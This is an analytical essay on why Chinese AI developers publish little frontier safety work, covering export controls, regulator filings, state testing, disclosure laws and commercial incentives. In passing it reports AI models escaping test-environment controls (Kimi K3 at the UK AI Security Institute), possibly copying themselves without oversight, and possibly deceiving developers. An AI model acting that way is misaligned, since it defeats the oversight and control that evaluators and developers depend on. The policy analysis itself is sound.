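| Systems that verify whether media are authentic in data crossing China's border, with at least 95% accuracy and recall | Ban | Deepfake detectors |
| Other deepfake detection systems, with at least 98% accuracy and recall | Licence | Deepfake detectors |
| Weights, source code and architecture of the largest or highest-ranked models | Licence | Model versions without refusals, and perhaps code for safety training |

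The export controls have no separate entry for safety evaluation. They also apply to transfers of technology, and sharing a test score or a table of thresholds transfers none. If Moonshot announced that Kimi had solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks (an invented example), it would not be exporting the ability to carry them out. It might well be exporting that ability if it sent a foreign institute the weights of a version with the refusals removed. The institute could still test the public model over the internet, since the ministry has said that the controls do not cover API access.

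A good safety record could help bring a model under the export licence requirement. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model counts as large or leading if it took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. The possible measures include "safety performance", although it would be odd to enforce the rule on the basis of a safety ranking.

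The draft exempts AI technology that is already in the public domain. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would not cover work released as open source or in academic papers, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This makes it hard to argue that the government wants to stop companies from publishing research. But a company releasing a new method can't point to an earlier release to claim the exemption, and the promised automatic licences for open-source work would apply only to restricted technologies. The developer of a banned technology, such as an unusually good attack generator for testing defences, would have to ask whether the first paper about it counted as an export.

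It is also uncertain how automatic those licences will be. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, written after he moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that China has no established procedure for issuing them for technology. For imported goods, they usually take ten working days. He expects open-source releases to continue because officials seem more interested in monitoring them than obstructing them, but he notes that the ministries could use the system to delay or block a release. Early signs suggest the system is being applied lightly. *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed a state broadcaster's 22 October report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

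The controls also came too late to explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed nothing about biological or cyber risks before June 2026. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June, four months before the ministries announced the draft. The controls may make Chinese companies more careful about cyber research in 2027.

Chinese rules therefore allow companies to publish most safety work. They forbid or restrict publishing a few narrow categories, such as unpatched flaws, attack code and classified work, and they may soon restrict some tools. None of them prevents a company from publishing a safety framework, its model's score on a virology test, or a test of whether the model deceives its developers.

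### Testing by a state-affiliated institute

CAICT offers companies another way to have their models tested. In 2026 it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it planned to issue certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI. An industry alliance helps it recruit participants. The five groups of tests cover the model, the platform used to develop it, applications such as AI smartphones, the use of AI for security work, and the underlying infrastructure. Some tests are closer to frontier safety than anything in the filing, including one on the safety of models that write code and another on how autonomously AI can code.

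CAICT's earlier results suggest that readers can expect to learn little about specific models. In July 2025 it published tests of 15 coding models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. It rated one as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It named the three companies but kept most of the results anonymous, so readers generally can't match a rating to a model. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model, released in 2025, rose 200 percent when testers tried to provoke it.

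It did name DeepSeek's R1 in a test it ran with Ant Group, the financial technology company. They found sensitive content in 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes and called this a new type of content security risk.

Anonymous results show how safety information can exist in China without being much use to outsiders. CAICT may tell a company more about its model's poor results than it tells the public, and it gives companies whose models do well a certificate to show customers. But these tests are also evidence against an official ban on the subject, because a ministry's own think tank told the public that two of 15 models carried a high risk. Since all three companies release open weights, CAICT may not have needed their help to test the models, so we can't tell from the results what the companies themselves had tested.

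### Laws that require publication

American companies publish more partly because the law now requires some of them to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must explain what kind of material they removed and why. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

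No Chinese company appears to have reached the threshold. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the law's threshold of 10^26. The commerce ministry's draft uses the same threshold. If Alibaba trained a model that large and offered it in California, China could require a licence to export the weights, and California could require the company to publish its risk assessments. Alibaba's response would be good evidence of whether it had done any.

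The European Union relies more on private reporting. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, so the largest Chinese models would qualify if their developers offered them in Europe. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework and a report on each model, and send both to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. No Chinese developer had signed when the requirements began to apply in August 2025.

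The European system therefore looks a little like the Chinese filing, since in both cases a regulator reads a document that the public doesn't. But a developer that follows the European code has to tell the AI Office about biological and cyber risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, while one that files with the CAC has to report on political content, discrimination and privacy.

Foreign disclosure duties explain only a small part of the difference in how much safety work Chinese and American companies publish, because the leading American companies started publishing before those duties existed. OpenAI released a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic published its first safety framework that September, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, more than a year and a half before SB 53 took effect. The companies had other reasons to publish, including promises to governments,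 pressure from their own staff and a wish to influence the coming rules.

A duty doesn't guarantee much either. Mistral signed the European code but had no published framework and came last in the July 2026 index, while Meta refused to sign but had a framework and a better grade. The comparison is slightly unfair to the code, since the European Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026. The new laws will probably matter more in the future, because they make it harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to stop publishing and force less willing companies to publish at least a minimum. If the laws work, the gap between American and Chinese companies could widen even if Chinese companies do nothing differently.

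### Is it enough to tell the regulator?

The second claim, that a private channel removes the need to publish, is more plausible. A Chinese company can't legally launch a public chatbot without the CAC's approval. A long English system card won't help it get that approval, so a manager could reasonably question spending weeks on one. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, described a similar reliance on private contact in an interview summarised by ChinAI. She said Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government."

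Reporting to regulators explains well why companies keep content security work private. They must do the work and officials read it, while foreign readers might use it to embarrass them. We should therefore expect regulators to hold a lot of unpublished material.

This explanation works less well for frontier safety. Foreign customers, investors and researchers might also care about a dangerous-capability test, but they don't see the filing, so a company that wanted their trust would still have something to gain from publishing. American companies also report to governments in private, but they don't treat this as a substitute for publication. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information and also to send California's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Chinese companies publish detailed technical reports on how they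 build their models, although no regulator asks them to.

More importantly, reporting to regulators gives companies a reason not to do the work at all. If the CAC matters most to companies, and it requires 2,000 questions about content and none about pathogens, a busy company will write the content questions and leave pathogens untested. Zhang's "timely reporting" could mean that companies privately tell officials about dangerous results, but they can report only what they have looked for, and she says no rule requires them to look regularly.

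## Does admitting a risk invite trouble at home or abroad?

Even when the law allows a company to publish, its managers may worry about the consequences. A report that a model can help with cyber attacks might alarm regulators and investors in China, and it might give the American government another reason to restrict the company. Both fears are plausible, but the evidence for the domestic one is indirect and the foreign one is undocumented.

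### Why a warning might cost money in China

Sarah Sun, executive director of the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, argued in September 2025 that admitting risks invites trouble for Chinese companies at home. Her comments came after a newspaper reported that DeepSeek had privately evaluated its models for severe risks. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, reports that she contrasted Chinese companies with OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly publish risk assessments, partly to support their fundraising. Chang and Hsiao add that Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because a model that looks risky has trouble winning acceptance from China's regulators and investors.

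A warning about a model's cyber abilities could help a company raise money, because investors may treat it as an advertisement. If a model can find the flaws in a bank's network, it can probably also help the bank repair them.

Investors in China may react differently because some of them are governments. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that central and local governments are both seeking shares in start-ups. Local leaders have to show results on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. If their city owned part of an AI company, they would want the company to succeed, but they might also have to answer for a product that it had called dangerous.

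This account of the incentives is sensible, but it rests on expert opinion. Chang and Hsiao give no example of a company that lost an approval or an investor after admitting a risk. We can learn more from how the Chinese authorities treat the subject.

### What Chinese officials say about loss of control

Since 2024, Chinese authorities have publicly discussed the risk that humans could lose control of advanced AI. TC260, the standards committee behind the 2024 content rules, has published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance, and all three address this risk.

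| Version | Date | Main passage on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; a new principle calls for "preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | AI already shows signs of improving itself at a growing pace, which might exceed human foresight and control |

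The first two rows are based on *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and the third comes from the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought in companies and research institutes to write the newest version. So part of the industry has already helped write an official document that warns about AI escaping human control.

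Senior officials use similar language. President Xi Jinping spoke of loss of control at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* identified this as his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems. Frontier risk evaluations test for these kinds of behaviour.

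It is less clear how much officials worry about these risks in practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the framework isn't binding, although it may preview future standards and regulations. DigiChina's contributors doubted that Xi meant what foreign safety researchers mean by the phrase. AI Safety in China reported in autumn 2025 that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

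At the 2026 conference, Graylin found that his contacts close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as security and control of information, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the companies' priorities. His co-author Paul Triolo, who also attended, saw a major change in thinking since the previous year and a growing network of institutes able to test advanced models. These observations are compatible, since Triolo was mostly describing research institutes and Graylin was describing regulators and companies.

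Officials don't treat the risk as a forbidden subject, though they may rank it low. A company would hardly get into trouble for using a phrase that Xi has used in a public speech. If publishing is dangerous in China, the reason must be more specific than the subject.

### Foreign warnings in the Chinese media

Chinese readers can also find Western essays about extreme risk. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four such essays. The essays included *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. All four appeared to be freely accessible in mainland China. Of the sources, 85 percent took no position on the essays. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered both *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay.

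Chinese editors were more careful about China itself. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it. The financial news provider Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The researcher thought editors had probably made such cuts without instructions from the state, and concluded that the essays were "not systematically politicized". Editors apparently had little to worry about when they printed a warning that AI might escape human control, as long as it didn't accuse the Party.

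Prominent Chinese scientists discuss the same risks in their own names. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. Many of the speeches Logogram cites were given in Chinese to entirely Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners.

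The mood became less friendly in September 2026, when several American executives called for slower development. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fearmongering" on 14 September, the day TC260 released the third version of its framework. The next day he said countries should strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

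These statements are consistent if Beijing objected to American companies' motives rather than to the idea of severe risk. But they could still make a Chinese company cautious. If Moonshot had published an American-style warning about its next model that week, some readers might have thought it was siding with the Americans.

### Other people's models and one's own

The state has even supported work that links severe risks to particular Chinese products. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for monitoring and managing risks from the most advanced models, along with an analysis that applied it to Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes both documents as a significant step forward for China, with methods and a choice of risks closer to those of British and American evaluators.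 The laboratory used Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute.

According to Chang and Hsiao, another study from the laboratory warned that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight, and it drew particular attention to versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The study did DeepSeek no visible harm. By July 2026, Graylin was describing the company as partly state-owned, with a valuation based on its reputation as a national champion and the expectation of state support.

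However, a company risks less from an outsider's finding than from its own admission. DeepSeek could ignore the laboratory's study or question its methods. If DeepSeek had published the same finding, it would have shown that it knew about the problem, and an official could have asked why it released the model anyway. The laboratory also took less of a risk by publishing. Although it builds its own models, it is a government-supported research institution and can use a worrying result about someone else's product to argue for more research.

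Z.ai is the main counterexample. In August 2026, it warned that its model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and worked with vetted security partners during the delay.

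Z.ai's warning shows that a Chinese company can publicly describe its own model as dangerous. It also fits the American half of Sun's argument, because it doubled as publicity. The Axios headline compared Z.ai's model with the best American ones, a comparison a Chinese start-up would welcome. But this is only one company and one kind of risk. Cyber skill is close to programming skill, which customers want, while few customers would pay more for a model that is good at making pathogens or deceiving its developers. Regulators or investors may also have complained to Z.ai in private.

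Admitting a risk could do a company more harm as Chinese rules develop. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may sort open-weight models into tiers by risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the governance framework has included a scheme for grading AI risks since its second version. The proposed export controls would require a licence for flaw-finding AI that exceeds set benchmarks. A company that published a high cyber score would give officials the number they need to put its model in a stricter category.

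This gives companies a more specific reason to keep quiet than a general fear of looking risky. But the framework's grading scheme isn't binding, and the export controls came too late to explain why Chinese companies published so little in 2024 and 2025. Officials could also test a model themselves or demand the results in private.

On balance, admitting risks in a company's own products seems more sensitive than discussing AI risk in general. Officials, scientists and journalists in China all discuss severe risks, and state-backed researchers name particular models, while companies rarely publish such findings about their own products. This pattern fits Sun's explanation, but we would also see it if the companies had no findings to publish, so it doesn't show that any company held back a result.

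### American restrictions and accusations

Chinese companies have more concrete reasons to worry about Washington. Organisations under American jurisdiction generally can't trade with companies and institutions on the US Commerce Department's Entity List or transfer technology to them. The department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025 and BAAI two months later. According to an AI Frontiers article on China's safety institutions, such listings usually rest on ties to foreign military activity, and BAAI's will probably discourage even contacts that remain legal.

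When Graylin asked people at the Shanghai conference about relations with the United States, they complained most about export controls and the Entity List. Their most frequent request was removal from such lists, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. Trouble abroad also costs Chinese AI companies more than it used to, since a growing share of their revenue comes from foreign markets.

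American politicians have also targeted Chinese models. Lawfare reports that the annual defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the costly programme that removed Huawei equipment from American telephone networks.

The accusations behind such measures mostly concern the companies' relations with the state and their rivals. In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security collects many of them:

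- Procurement records show that the Chinese military is adopting AI systems, particularly from Alibaba and DeepSeek.
- Beihang University, which works closely with the military, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions.
- An Australian security firm linked a researcher at Zhipu to a network of thousands of fake social media accounts aimed at Americans.
- Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say that others have trained models on the outputs of theirs, and they have named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

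A careful company might expect a safety report to strengthen accusations against it. If its model scored high on a network attack test, an American official could use the score to argue that the model is useful to the Chinese military. A full account of how the company trained its model to refuse harmful requests could show that some of the training examples came from Claude or ChatGPT. The second problem is easier to avoid, because a company can publish a test score without describing its training data.

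Chinese companies could plausibly fear that the United States would punish them for admitting risks, but none of the American measures described here is known to have relied on a company's own safety disclosures. The reported grounds are military ties, espionage and dependence on Chinese technology, all of which Washington can pursue without a system card. The lack of examples isn't very reassuring, though, because Chinese companies have disclosed so little that American officials have had almost nothing to use against them.

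### How *Red Lines* used the evidence

*Red Lines* is a good test of the fear that admitting a risk invites trouble, because Remler was looking for evidence that Chinese AI threatens American security. He drew on benchmarks, published model documents, threat reports and accounts of how people use the models. His most damaging safety findings came from people outside the companies, including US government testers and academic researchers.

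His treatment of biology is typical in that it relies on findings that didn't depend on an admission by the companies. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 percent on the text questions in an outside virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent. On a separate benchmark of harmful biology questions, when companies moved to reasoning models, refusals fell from 98 to 6 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan models, from 96 to 7 percent for ByteDance's Doubao, and from 34 to less than 1 percent for MiniMax. Staying silent didn't protect any of these companies from the criticism.

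Remler also quoted Chinese companies' boasts about their models. MiniMax claimed that M2.7 had done an estimated 30 to 50 percent of the work in its own development, and Moonshot claimed that Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 subordinate agents. Such claims help an American hawk at least as much as a virology score would, yet the companies published them. If they were silent about safety mainly because they feared giving Washington evidence, we would expect them to be more modest about their models' abilities.

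The use of Concordia AI's test results comes closest to confirming the fear. Remler's charts of cyber capabilities draw partly on standardised tests by Concordia, a Beijing organisation that tests models to improve safety, alongside American government tests, academic work and the system cards of Anthropic and xAI. The report containing those charts recommends closer American scrutiny of Chinese AI. A manager at one of the companies tested might well conclude that published safety data will end up in such reports. However, the scores came from Concordia rather than the companies, and they measured ability, so they show how Americans might use a company's disclosure but are not an example of such use.

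A lack of disclosure also counted against the companies. Remler wrote that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions testing for biological risks, and he concluded that Chinese developers had "done nothing to address them". That goes further than the evidence, because a company may have run tests that it left out of its papers, but this possibility did not affect his conclusion. He also cited American companies' extensive documentation to argue that people exaggerate the dangers of American AI.

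Chinese companies might not get the same credit if they published more. Remler took the recovery in refusal rates on the harmful biology questions as a sign that developers had adjusted their models to match published scores. He also called China's AI governance framework "an instrument of political control". He might doubt a Chinese system card that reported good results, and he would have more to criticize if the results were bad.

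### What silence costs

Silence also has drawbacks. It contributed to the failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, and *Red Lines* cites a Stanford transparency index on which Alibaba and DeepSeek scored worse than the leading American companies, partly because they disclosed too little about security testing. Foreign customers may draw similar conclusions. A hospital or bank choosing between two cheap models has some reason to prefer the one whose maker explains how it was tested.

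Without information from the companies, other people will also make their own guesses. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said the Chinese might "have things privately that are really, really good". He was talking about capable models, but outsiders face the same uncertainty about safety work. Remler worries that Chinese developers know about weaknesses in their models that foreign users don't, and that the Chinese government could exploit this difference in knowledge. A company that hides such a weakness strengthens that suspicion.

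Staying silent also does little to hide what an open-weight model can do, since outsiders can test it themselves. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish its own assessment of each major Chinese release within 72 hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to The Straits Times. When outsiders report such a result first, the company loses the chance to explain what it knew and what it has done about it.

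A manager may still prefer silence. The harm from silence builds up slowly and is shared by all Chinese companies, while a company that admits a risk could itself be in trouble the next day. A company in Hangzhou probably worries less about a low grade from an American nonprofit than about a call from the CAC.

A company's fear of trouble also depends on what its tests found. It would have good reason to hesitate before publishing evidence that its model could break into networks or help someone make a weapon. If the model failed every virology task, the company would have much less to fear from Beijing or Washington, and might even welcome the publicity. Fear of punishment can therefore explain why alarming results stay private, but it doesn't explain well why reassuring ones are missing too. It is an even weaker explanation for missing safety frameworks, because a company can promise to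 test for a danger without admitting that its model poses one.

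## Does competition reward silence, and more in China than elsewhere?

Wherever an AI company is based, a safety report takes time to write and may help a competitor. The rewards for publishing seem to be smaller in China, which could lead a Chinese company to keep its safety work private or to do less of it.

### What a company can lose and gain

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the research programme MATS, argues that Western AI companies may have commercial reasons to hoard safety research. A company may want to be known as the only safe one, or may save a technique until stricter laws make it valuable. Some safety methods also make a model more useful. A method that stops a model from cheating on its training tasks, for example, would interest anyone who sells a coding assistant. A company may also hesitate to publish a safeguard it can't afford to use,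 because critics would ask why it doesn't.

The essay suggests that duller reasons probably account for most unpublished work. A good paper takes a lot of effort, researchers are busy with the next release, and much safety engineering isn't original enough to publish.

Publishing can also bring customers, recruits, investors and influence. The last column of this table is a judgement about how each drawback or benefit differs for a Chinese company.

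| What is at stake | Effect of publishing | In China, compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Rivals can copy a safeguard | Smaller loss, because companies already publish many methods |
| Data | Rivals can reuse test questions and refusal examples | Similar loss |
| Failure rates | Rivals, journalists and lawyers can quote them | Similar loss |
| Staff time | Researchers write reports instead of improving models | Larger loss for start-ups |
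| Release speed | A launch may have to wait for tests | Larger loss for start-ups |
| Customers | Some buyers trust the model more | Smaller gain at home |
| Recruits | Safety researchers may want to join | Unclear |
| Investors | The company may look more serious | Probably a smaller gain |
| Influence on rules | Lawmakers may borrow from a company's policy | Smaller gain |

The difference in influence comes from how each country makes its rules. The leading American companies published safety frameworks before California required them, so lawmakers had examples to work from. A Chinese company can shape the rules without publishing anything, because it can help write them. Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) says that the company worked on four standards in 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the national content standard.

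Publishing failure rates is awkward for companies everywhere, partly because of lawsuits. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over film and cartoon characters that appeared in the output of its video generator, Hailuo AI. MiniMax put the worst case at $75 million, nearly as much as its 2025 revenue of $79 million (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The case is about copyright, but a company in that position has reason to be careful about documenting its products' faults. MiniMax also told investors that users might sue it for failing to warn them of dangers, so silence carries a legal risk too.

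### Price wars and small budgets

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. At the time, an article on the investor site Stockopedia described both companies as under financial pressure from research costs and "Darwinian price wars" against much richer rivals. MiniMax spent $189 million on research and development in 2024, about six times its revenue. Z.ai spent 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, more than four times its revenue.

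These companies also release models quickly. Z.ai launched GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-4.6 in September and GLM-4.7 in December. A full system card for each would have required three rounds of testing in about six months, and a rival could have released its own model while Z.ai was still testing.

A small company has few people to spare for safety work. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74 percent of them (about 285 people) in research and development. A team of eleven, like the one that tested Claude Opus 4.7 for biological and chemical risks, would have been about 4 percent of that research and development staff.

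Cost is a weaker excuse. Eleven such specialists, at an assumed $200,000 each a year, would cost about 1 percent of MiniMax's research spending in 2024. Running a public set of virology questions would cost far less.

Small budgets don't explain why the larger companies publish so little safety work. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can afford any test that Anthropic runs, yet Alibaba Cloud got the same F for risk assessment as Z.ai in the July 2026 index. If lack of money were the main obstacle, we would expect Alibaba to have published much more than Z.ai.

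Pressure on time and staff is also a poor explanation for hidden safety work. It could be why a finished test might stay in an internal spreadsheet instead of becoming a polished report, but a start-up that can't spare anyone to write up a test may not have the staff to run it either.

### What business customers ask for

In its prospectus, MiniMax described what users and business customers increasingly want from AI models:

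- broad knowledge that they can combine with their own data
- faster and cheaper answers
- privacy, security and data controls that satisfy regulators and internal rules
- memory, tools and the ability to complete tasks without supervision

The third item is the closest to safety, but it concerns the customer's own data and legal duties. A bank worried about leaking client records can ask for a model that runs on its own servers, which Z.ai offers. The bank would learn little about leaks from a test of whether the model can help someone grow a virus.

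Z.ai's customers seem to have similarly practical concerns. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* lists five that Z.ai named in its prospectus. They include the recruitment site Zhaopin, which used Z.ai's technology for a chatbot that helps jobseekers and recruiters, and the dairy producer Mengniu, which used it for an "AI nutritionist". Bad dietary advice or a forbidden political remark would embarrass Mengniu, so it would want to know how Z.ai prevents both.

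Z.ai advertises the kinds of safety that such customers can use. It told investors that GLM-4.5 had the lowest rate of made-up answers in China and the second-lowest in the world on one public ranking. It also holds certificates for information security, privacy and how it manages its AI systems. A procurement officer can quickly check for the last of these, ISO/IEC 42001, without reading any test results.

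American customers probably don't ask much about biological risks either. A biological weapon made with a model's help would mostly harm people who never bought the model, so ordinary buyers have little reason to pay to prevent it. Customer demand therefore can't be the main reason OpenAI and Anthropic publish biological tests. Their staff, investors and governments have pushed them toward publishing, and Chinese companies seem to face less of this pressure.

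How much a Chinese company earns abroad may affect its behaviour less than who its foreign customers are. MiniMax earned more than 70 percent of its 2025 revenue outside China, but Remler found that Chinese technical papers, including MiniMax's, don't mention biological testing. Part of that revenue came from consumer products such as the companion app Talkie, whose users probably don't read system cards. Hospitals and governments would ask harder questions about safety than those users do.

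### What the companies told investors

A prospectus is a useful place to look for safety work because the company has to describe the risks it considers material to investors and also wants to persuade them to buy its shares. Z.ai and MiniMax therefore had reason to discuss both what could go wrong with their models and anything impressive they were doing about it.

MiniMax discussed severe risks more openly in its prospectus than one would expect from its model papers. In a section on AI safety risks, it warned that its systems might pursue goals that conflict with those of users or society, that advanced models could develop unexpected abilities such as strategic planning or deception, and that competitive pressure might make the dangers worse. The section also covers fraud, false information, privacy, cyber attacks and emotional dependence on chatbots, but its examples don't include biological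 weapons.

MiniMax told investors that its AI might learn to deceive people and still listed on schedule, which is further evidence that Chinese companies can mention severe risks in public. But the warning is hypothetical, and it doesn't show that anyone at MiniMax had tested for deception. Lawyers write such passages to protect a company if something later goes wrong.

In its discussion of safety risks, MiniMax does not say which tests it ran, what the results were or how many people worked on the tests. Elsewhere in the prospectus, under the heading "Alignment with humans", it describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. This passage is in an overview of technical progress, next to one on how much text a model can process at once, and MiniMax presents alignment there as a way to make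 a better product.

Z.ai's summary of its prospectus lists six strengths, including its range of models, academic roots and open-source strategy, but safety is not among them. The company compared GLM-4.5 with rivals on twelve benchmarks: seven for reasoning, three for agentic tasks and two for coding. It reported a combined score of 63.2 across all twelve, but no equivalent score for safety.

The companies' plans for the money they raised are no more informative. Z.ai allotted about 70 percent to research on its models and 10 percent each to its developer platform, to partnerships and investments, and to general expenses. MiniMax allotted 70 percent to model research, 20 percent to products and 10 percent to general expenses. Neither plan has a main category for safety. The research budgets could include some safety work, but investors can't tell how much.

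Z.ai disclosed more in its first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report*, which follows the Hong Kong exchange's reporting code. The report describes an ethics committee that reviews models before development and before launch, a filter with more than 500,000 sensitive terms, and a "Blue Team" that tests the company's defences. It also sets out a ban on using Z.ai's technology in lethal autonomous weapons.

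The details suggest that most of this work is content security. Z.ai claims fifty times the national standard's minimum of 10,000 keywords. It mentions the Blue Team together with the list of terms and the rules for refusing questions, which suggests that the team mainly tries to get forbidden content past the filters. Z.ai also told its investors, in English, that it designs its annotation rules to match the core socialist values, so it is not very anxious to hide from foreign shareholders that it does censorship-related training.

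In its social responsibility report, Z.ai gives its electricity use to the nearest kilowatt-hour and explains that it encourages double-sided printing. Its account of ethics and security doesn't mention any test for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks. This may be because the exchange asks for energy figures in its code but not for frontier risk evaluations. Even so, the report was a natural place to mention such a test without revealing the score.

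### Why publish the weights but not the tests?

Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for missing safety results because Chinese companies already publish things that are far more useful to competitors. Z.ai released GLM-4.5's weights on the day it launched the model, so a rival can run them, study them or build a product on them. DeepSeek and others also publish detailed accounts of how they train their models. A virology score or a list of risk thresholds would give a competitor almost nothing by comparison.

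But companies that release weights usually keep their training data private, and often their training code. Only four of the 95 notable models released in 2025 were fully open source, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly AI Index. A Chinese company that withholds its examples of dangerous questions and proper refusals is therefore treating them like the rest of its data. General secrecy can explain why these examples are missing, but a company can publish a test score or a safety framework without them.

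Open weights may replace safety reports as a way to win trust. Customers can't inspect Claude, so they have to rely on what Anthropic says about it, but they can download GLM, test it, keep it offline and continue using it if Z.ai goes bankrupt. That makes a long safety report from Z.ai less valuable to them, although the public still has an interest in knowing whether the model is dangerous.

Releasing weights also makes some safety results harder to present well. Anthropic can report that a model has a dangerous ability and then describe the filters and account checks that stop people from using that ability. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusal training and run it without the developer's filters. An honest report would have to include results from a model without these protections, and the company couldn't promise to fix a problem later because the weights would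 already be on other people's computers. Any open-weight developer faces this difficulty, but it affects more of the leading companies in China than in the United States.

The contrast more plausibly arises because safety results bring less credit than other results, because they carry more risk, or because the companies have less to report.

Companies may advertise capability rather than safety because safety brings them less credit. A high coding score can put a model at the top of a public ranking, where developers will see it and try it. Z.ai told investors about its place on several rankings and the more than 45 million downloads of its open models. Safety work brings much less credit. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and still got a D-. It does publish results that appeal to customers, such as those on made-up answers and cyber skill.

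A company might hide a bad safety result because it risks worse publicity than other bad results. If a model does badly on a mathematics benchmark, its maker can choose another benchmark and few people will care, but opponents will quote for years a finding that the model explains how to make a pathogen more infectious. Fear of bad publicity, like fear of punishment, can't explain why good results or safety frameworks are missing.

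If Chinese companies have less to report, that would explain why both results and frameworks are missing. It would also fit Z.ai's report to shareholders, which describes filters and committees at length but doesn't mention frontier tests. This explanation doesn't require a special motive for secrecy, though companies could still have run a few private tests whose results nobody thought worth publishing.

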